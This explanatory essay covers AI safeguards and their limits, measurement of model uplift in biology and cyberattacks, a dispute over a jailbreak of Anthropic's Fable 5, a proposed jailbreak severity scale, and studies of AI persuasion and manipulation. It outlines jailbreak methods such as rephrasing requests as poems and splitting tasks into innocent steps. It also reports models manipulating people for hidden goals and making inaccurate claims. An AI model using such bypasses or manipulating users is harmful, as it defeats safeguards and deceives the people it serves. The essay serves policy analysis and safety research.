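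People outside the trusted group may also lose tools they need for defence. A small clinic faces the same criminals as a large bank but is less likely to have a specialist who can apply for access. Developers can reduce the loss by giving people the results of a skill without letting them use it directly. For example, Anthropic offers all its enterprise customers Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1. Better classifiers also help, as the biology update did. Independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them are still in a weak position, as are defenders in countries that the developer or its government does not trust.

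Determined users are likely to get past a model's safeguards some of the time. Rescorla describes research in which people did this with various models by rewriting forbidden requests as poems. Irregular points out that a user can also split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It says that ordinary software is never free of vulnerabilities either, but that those are generally easier to find and patch.

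Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, and a long run of blocked requests from one account is a warning sign. This is why developers combine classifiers with monitoring, and why Irregular's list includes refusing a request and watching what the user does next.

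In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who works on biological policy, finds some encouragement in Anthropic's reports of real attempts at misuse. In each case, the company said it had disrupted the activity and strengthened its defences. The reports are good evidence that safeguards catch some people who would otherwise have continued, but they cannot show how many people safeguards miss, because a company can report only the misuse it notices.

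Users of open-weight models can avoid most of these controls. A user who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the classifier, and the developer has no account to check or close. Refusal training is part of the model, but Rescorla notes that people can reverse it with little loss of the model's ability, and that versions without refusals are already widely available. A developer also cannot recall a released model, so one that seems safe today may become dangerous when somebody finds a better way to alter it.

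Restrictions on hosted models can still give defenders time. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, have historically been six months to a year behind the best closed models, although some recent ones come closer. During that time, defenders can use the stronger models to find and patch bugs before attackers have an equally good tool. The benefit depends on how quickly they do this. If a hospital has not updated its booking system by the time an open model can find the bug, the restriction will only have delayed the attack.

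A patched bug stays patched whether or not the attacker's tools improve. The four remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | What changes | What remains | Who bears the cost | When the work ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | The faulty code or design | The product's useful functions, normally intact | Mainly the supplier that writes it and the customers who install it | When customers have installed a patch that works |
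| Unlearning | The model's parameters, so that it performs badly on a subject | Often suppressed knowledge that further training can bring back | The developer, and users who need neighbouring knowledge | After one round if the removal lasts, but current methods often need further testing and repair |
| Refusal, including safe completions and classifiers | Which answers users receive | The capability | The developer, and legitimate users whose requests it blocks or answers only in part | Not while the model is in use, because people keep finding new jailbreaks |
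| Access control | Who can use the capability | The capability, at full strength for approved users | The developer that checks people, the people who apply, and those it turns away | Not while the capability is dangerous in the wrong hands |

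## Whether the danger lies in the model or in what it adds to existing tools

Restricting a skill in one model does little good if people can get the same help somewhere else. Researchers therefore try to measure a model's *uplift*, the chance that a person succeeds at a task with the model and other tools, minus the chance with the other tools alone. In symbols,

*U* = *P*(success with the model and other tools) − *P*(success with the other tools alone).

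Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 untrained people attempt a difficult laboratory task. With search engines, textbooks and videos, 10 of them would succeed. If they also had a model, 16 would. The model's uplift is the difference, 6 percentage points. A year later, a rival company releases a free model with which 15 of the 100 would succeed. The first model hasn't changed, and 16 people would still succeed with it, but its uplift is now 1 point because the existing tools now include the rival model.

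A software weakness doesn't disappear when other products share it. A buffer overflow, for example, happens when a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there, overwriting whatever is next to it. Attackers can use the mistake to crash the program or take control of it. The program's supplier still has to fix the mistake even if a competitor's program has the same one.

A product's security can still depend on other people's tools. For example, faster computers can make old cryptography breakable. But progress elsewhere makes that problem worse, whereas a rival's progress reduces how much a model adds to existing tools.

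If uplift is what makes a capability dangerous, an unchanged model can stop being dangerous once other tools offer the same help. This fits poorly with a list of weaknesses, which describes a product's faults regardless of what its competitors sell. A supporter of the flaw view can reply that the capability is still there and has only become less important. Similarly, a buffer overflow is still a flaw on a computer that no attacker can reach, though it matters less there.

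### Choosing what to compare the model with

The size of the uplift depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the tools the comparison group is allowed to use. A tester can set the baseline as no AI, rival models or the developer's previous model.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was harmless, but a test of a dangerous skill could use the same design. The pilot measured Fable 5's advantage over a model that was already good at programming, so a comparison with unaided people would probably have shown a larger effect.

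The pilot measured speed, which the formula above accounts for only if there is a deadline. Speed can matter a lot to an attacker who has to exploit a bug before the software's owner installs a patch.

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, which can mislead. An increase in the success rate from 1% to 3% is a ratio of 3 but adds two successes per hundred attempts, while an increase from 40% to 60% is a ratio of 1.5 but adds twenty. The difference in percentage points is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes.

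### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One group, of 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For the other 76, Active Site blocked all the AI tools it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results.

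The participants worked alone in a real laboratory over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. Three of their five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much help they could give, which may be more than the public could get from them.

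Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, a difference of one person that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. This 13.5-point difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

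The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A much larger effect is unlikely for those models and users. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

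The laboratory work was in some respects easier than a criminal's would be, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up equipment or join the separate tasks into one project. But many of them may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

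### Why the novices failed

Many people took the result as a sign that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that comes from experience and is hard to learn from text. If so, better advice might not help novices much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose which pieces to join and by what method. They could make this choice entirely on a computer.

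In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 finished the task. Many had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones, so fewer people failed at the laboratory bench than the original count suggested. By the new count, 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The 12 who finished are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

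The 41% may overstate the novices' practical skills, since people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the models had often given wrong advice, and developers can improve advice more easily than a novice's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and respond better to badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, though only such a trial can show whether better advice leads to more finished work.

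### Written tests and attack plans

Novices get much more help from AI on tests they can complete at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a set of biology tests. On one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. The paper describes the overall result as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and overall accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

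AISI found a similar gap in written work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Writing such a plan is an important step, but the Active Site trial shows why it can't be treated as equivalent to carrying one out.

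In the largest recent study, Amazon tested an unreleased model by asking 527 non-experts to plan attacks without carrying them out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) Some participants planned with a search engine, others had the model from the start, and a third group planned without the model and then used it to revise their work. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

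Amazon set a standard in advance for *material* uplift. The model had to improve both new and revised plans on at least one measure of quality, and the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the measure's range. Only radiological weapons met this standard. Biology and chemistry did not, even though specialists judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of the biology plans and 69% of the chemistry plans made with its help.

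A model can therefore teach at an expert's level and still add little to what people achieve with a search engine. People may be unable to use what it teaches, or they may find good enough instruction elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues recorded both the quality of the model's help and its uplift. The study's main limitation is that specialists had to estimate whether a plan would work. Amazon tested the model again after further safety training and changes to its content filters, and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

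### Uplift in cybersecurity, and the age of the results

Uplift also depends on who uses the model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study that AISI commissioned, tested 157 people on simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical training. Most of the study's uplift estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

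In this study, the models refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. The study therefore measured the models together with some of their safeguards, while Active Site had the classifiers switched off. An uplift figure for a model with safeguards can fall because the safeguards improve, even if the model's capability stays the same.

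| Trial and task | Success or score without AI | With AI | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*: all tests | About 5% | Over 17% | About 12 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*: virology test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 |
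| Aguirre and colleagues: easiest cyberattack, novices | – | – | 18 |

The models tested in the Active Site trial were at least six months old when Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and several stronger ones have come out since. Companies released four new leading models while the trial was running (METR, 2026). METR's account of the trial's lessons, written by a co-author of the trial, proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies use before each release are reliable. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so testing an extra model would add little to the cost.

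The same co-author warns that the trial covered only one danger, a novice learning laboratory work. Experts may gain more from AI when designing something new, but they are harder to recruit and their success is harder to measure. The proposed schedule also assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which is possible with a hosted model but not with an open-weight one.

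### The dispute over Fable 5

The biology trials mostly compared people with AI to people without it. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a case where the relevant comparison was between one model and its rivals.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Amazon's researchers soon reported the bypass they had used to obtain several software vulnerabilities and one demonstration exploit. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

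On 12 June, after the government learned of the report, the Commerce Department placed export controls on both models. Ma (2026) explains in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that the order barred Anthropic from providing the models to anyone outside the United States or to foreign nationals inside it, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

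David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the government's side the next day, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak that got past the barrier between the consumer model and the cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

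Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that if Mythos was a weapon, a bypass that let people operate it was hard to describe as anything but serious. Tom's Hardware also cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that the White House suspected a group linked to China of accessing Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it blocks access to its products from China.

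Anthropic argued that the technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. It found in tests that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If those results are right, the technique provided about zero uplift over other available models. Anthropic also argued that withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow jailbreak set a standard that would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

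Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, agreed with Anthropic on the technical point. After reading the Amazon researchers' findings, she wrote, "It's not a jailbreak." In her view, the prompts were defensive and defenders need the capabilities. She does not work for Anthropic, but Anthropic had shown her the findings, so the two sides had not arranged her review together.

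The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Suppose someone gets through a locked door at a bank and comes out with a leaflet the bank gives away in its lobby. The manager can say the bank has lost nothing, but a security inspector can still object that the door is supposed to stay shut. Anthropic's tests show what the researchers obtained by getting past the safeguard, while Sacks was worried about what the next person might obtain. His worry would be well founded if the same technique also gave access to the model's strongest skills. Anthropic says the technique did not, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

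The evidence is less helpful on whether Anthropic refused to act, because Sacks and Anthropic are both parties to the dispute. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it had moved quickly to deal with the bypass, but its account does not address the charge that Amodei had declined to act before the order. Both versions could be true if Anthropic thought the problem too minor to justify withdrawing the model, then fixed it when the government insisted.

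### The settlement and its cost

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

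The fix, an improved classifier, blocks the reported technique but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders can't weigh the disruption against the benefit.

The fix may have had little benefit, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 also declines, the user may get much the same answer. The fix makes more sense as a way to restore Anthropic's safety margin than to keep these particular bugs from attackers.

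The dispute may also have affected what developers tell the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that companies might keep more models to themselves and become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with officials. If he is right, ordering a recall over a finding with little uplift could make it harder for officials to learn about more serious findings.

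### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the assessor asks | What leads to a low score |
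|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same, or an expert has to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones. |
| Breadth | On how many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability. |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack? | The attacker needs many attempts and great skill in prompting models. |
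| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. |

The assessor adds up the scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, or if the developer had no way to deal with the jailbreak soon.

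Capability gain is the most important axis because a score of zero there makes the finding CJS-0, however broad, easy to use or well known the technique is. Existing tools don't necessarily make a jailbreak harmless, though. According to the technology news site IT Brief, a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in Log4j, a component that a huge number of Java programs use to log their activity. The vulnerability let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose that in December 2021 a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The attacker would have had a way into servers worldwide that nobody knew how to protect. The capability gain would have been high, and the assessor would then have scored the other three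 axes and reached a severe rating.

Suppose someone gets the same answer from a model today. Log4Shell is public knowledge, and every scanner can detect it. The capability gain is zero, so the assessor stops and records CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, and only the baseline has changed.

By the same reasoning, the finding that led to the export controls would probably be rated CJS-0, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were accurate. Anthropic therefore helped write a scale that supports its own side of the argument. Amazon, whose researchers reported the finding, is also working on the scale, which gives some protection against bias. It would be better protection if someone other than the developer decided what existing tools can do.

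### Comparison with software severity scores

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to score the severity of software vulnerabilities. CVSS gives a vulnerability a base score from 0 to 10, which depends on how an attacker can reach the faulty software, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and how badly the attack could harm confidentiality, integrity and availability.

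| | CVSS base score | CJS |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A vulnerability in a product | A technique for getting past a model's safeguards |
| Levels | None, low, medium, high and critical | The same five names |
| What makes the score zero | No harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability | No gain over existing tools |
| Effect of better tools elsewhere | None | The score can fall, even to zero |
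| Log4Shell in December 2021 | 10.0 | Severe, for a jailbreak that finds it |
| Log4Shell today | 10.0 | CJS-0, for a jailbreak that finds it |

CVSS users can calculate a separate score that adjusts the base score for whether attackers have a working exploit and how much the affected computer matters to its owner. The base score itself doesn't change. CJS has no equivalent of the base score, because scoring starts with the comparison with other tools.

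Both systems suit their purposes. CVSS helps the owners of computers decide what to patch. A server that still runs the old version of Log4j is as open to attack as it was in 2021, so a lower base score would mislead its owner. CJS helps an AI developer decide how urgently to close a jailbreak. Closing a jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell would not protect the server, since any attacker with a scanner can find the same flaw.

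A list of dangerous capabilities could describe what a model can do, much as a CVSS base score describes a vulnerability, and record its uplift over existing tools separately, with the date and the baseline. If a rival model caught up, only the uplift entry would need revising.

### When every developer advances together

A measure based on rival models has an obvious blind spot. Suppose two companies release equally good models each year. The invented figures below show how many novices would succeed at a harmful task:

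| Year | No AI | Either company's model | Uplift over the rival's model | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 5% | 20% | 0 points | 15 points |
| 3 | 5% | 40% | 0 points | 35 points |

Each year, both companies can truthfully say that their model adds nothing to what people can get from the other's. By the third year, novices with AI are eight times as likely to succeed as those without it, but no comparison between the two models has shown any increase. The zero-gain rule has the same effect on jailbreaks, because a jailbreak of either model scores zero when the other model gives the same help.

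Comparing each model with its predecessor can also hide the change. If a company raises an alarm when a model adds 10 points of uplift over the previous one, and each new model adds 8, five releases will add 40 points without raising an alarm.

Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise a CJS level above the calculated score, but this may not solve the problem, because under the draft, scoring also stops when the capability gain is zero. It is unclear whether reviewers could still raise the level of such a finding, and a reviewer who looks at one jailbreak at a time may have no reason to try.

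The best reply is that uplift over rivals is meant to help estimate how much safer people would be if this company fixed this jailbreak or withdrew this model, not to show how dangerous AI has become. In the third year of the example, withdrawing one model would leave the success rate at 40%, because people would switch to the other model. Calling the jailbreak an emergency would make things somewhat worse for honest users and protect almost nobody.

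If this reply is right, developers need a second measure that does not depend on what their rivals' models can do. The Active Site trial provides one because its comparison group had no AI. If Active Site repeated the trial every six months, the results would show the growing effect of AI as a whole, as the last column of the table does. Amazon's ratings of how well its model teaches serve a similar purpose, as does OpenAI's Critical threshold, which depends on what a model can do regardless of whether another company's model can do the same.

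A comparison group without AI becomes less realistic each year, since anyone planning an attack can use a chatbot. It is also hard to maintain, and four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI to help them study. Even so, an unrealistic baseline can be useful if it stays the same, just as economists measure growth using a past year's prices even though nobody pays them any more.

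The reply works when a developer has to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is less convincing as a defence of releasing a model. If both companies in the example restricted the skill, the success rate could fall from 40% to nearly 5%. Neither can achieve that alone, and each can point to the other as a reason to do nothing. A government that assessed the two models together would see an uplift of 35 percentage points, and could require both companies to act.

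Joint action of this kind works only while the companies control the models. Once people have downloaded an equally capable open-weight model, new rules for hosted models cannot bring the success rate back to 5%. The higher baseline is then permanent, and the remaining protection has to come from measures such as DNA screening and software patches, which work no matter which model an attacker uses.

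## Whether persuasion is a dangerous skill or a harmful way of behaving

Neither DNA screening nor a software patch can protect a person from a persuasive message. Persuasion also has many good uses. Teachers, doctors and advertisers try to change what people think or do, and a model that explains things well will probably be persuasive too. Harmful persuasion can't be identified by a secret fact, as dangerous work on a pathogen may be, or by a forbidden step, such as running an exploit against a live server.

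Persuasion is hard to fit into any of the three views of dangerous capabilities. People who hold the flaw view have to show that something is wrong with the product, but companies may buy a tutoring or sales model partly because it is persuasive. People who hold the feature view place the fault outside the model, for example in code it examined, but with persuasion the fault may be in the reader's mind. On the dual-use view, a developer can control a hazard by checking who gets access, but a persuasive model's user may be its victim. An identity check would not protect someone who asks a chatbot which supplement to buy and gets a slanted answer.

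### How manipulation differs from persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses *persuasion* for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is the harmful kind. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. A manipulator gets around the person's reasoning or weakens it, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

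The philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as inducing a "faulty mental state", which may be a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the facts. If a chatbot truthfully tells an investor that a fund once lost half its value, the investor's worry fits the facts. If the chatbot invents a midnight deadline, the investor hurries for no good reason. Both messages cause anxiety, but only the second is manipulative, so a developer cannot detect manipulation just by looking for emotional language.

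Someone still has to judge which mental states are faulty, and in politics people often disagree about which ones are. A developer that trained its model not to make voters too afraid of climate change or immigration would have to decide how much fear was too much.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does *process harm*, because it disrespects a person's ability to decide. It does *outcome harm* only if it works and the new belief or action is bad for that person. Process harm depends on the model's propensity to manipulate, while outcome harm depends partly on its capability to change minds. A model may manipulate people constantly without convincing anyone, or change many minds using sound arguments.

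### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments on this skill measured persuasion in general, without separating out manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

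Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The researchers then compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a system trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
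| Replacing OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o with its March 2025 version | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the gain of 3.5 points probably came from what OpenAI did after the initial training. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9. That is roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not have needed the best model on the market to be that persuasive.

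Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, made little difference to how persuasive models were. They were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

That sounds like rational persuasion, except that many of the claims were wrong. Across all the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate.

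A false claim is a flaw by any sensible definition. Vendors that refuse reports of false statements may call such statements expected behaviour, but they do not claim that the statements are true. Persuasive skill is different, because a model that changed just as many minds using only accurate and fairly chosen facts would be doing what a good teacher does.

The experiments also suggest that a developer could make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training open-weight models to copy successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points, with no significant change in persuasiveness. The false claims therefore seem to be more a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds. But an accurate model could still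 do harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the propagandist showed.

### AI against expert persuaders

A model that only matched an ordinary person would mainly make persuasion cheaper. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled persuaders. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, using models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best performers in the last three groups could win up to £1,000.

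| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (a later experiment) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It narrowed but did not close the gap. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

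AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When limited to human speed and length, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Matching some of the world's best debaters is still impressive, especially for a system that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

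People were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models.

AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

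The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

These participants had volunteered for online studies, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can persuade people who are willing to talk to it, but much weaker evidence about how many opinions it would change in an election.

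### Manipulation by a commercial model

Akbulut and colleagues tested how often a model manipulates people and whether doing so helps it succeed. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial Google model, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. For one group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

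Another AI system checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for them, and in 8.8% when they had not. But both versions changed people's views on policy about equally often, and both did better than the cards. In the finance and health studies, asking for manipulation helped on some measures and made no clear difference on others.

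Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to end up agreeing when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

Developers therefore learn little about how many minds a model can change by counting its manipulative replies, or about its methods by counting the minds it changes. The 8.8% figure also does not describe ordinary use, because the model had a hidden goal. A customer could still face the same situation if a company instructed its shopping assistant to secretly favour one brand.

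Results in one field did not predict results in another. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where the version told not to deceive did worse than the cards on one measure. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health. Akbulut and colleagues think the model's safety training on medical topics may have contributed, and note that the health cards were unusually convincing.

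### How OpenAI, Google and the EU classify it

OpenAI made persuasion one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three other ways OpenAI handles persuasion: the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, such as covert influence operations. All three deal with how the model behaves or what people do with it.

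In its new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical reason in these rules for leaving persuasion out: the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. He objects that people might be unable to stop or undo mass persuasion once it had begun. Fortune (2025) reported that other critics also singled out the removal of persuasion.

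The later experiments support both sides. AI's effect on opinions faded over several months, which favours OpenAI's position, since opinions that drift back are not permanently damaged. But an election is held on a particular day, and the winner stays in office after voters' opinions drift back. OpenAI's severity threshold also fits a stolen election poorly, because the theft may injure nobody and its harm is hard to measure in money.

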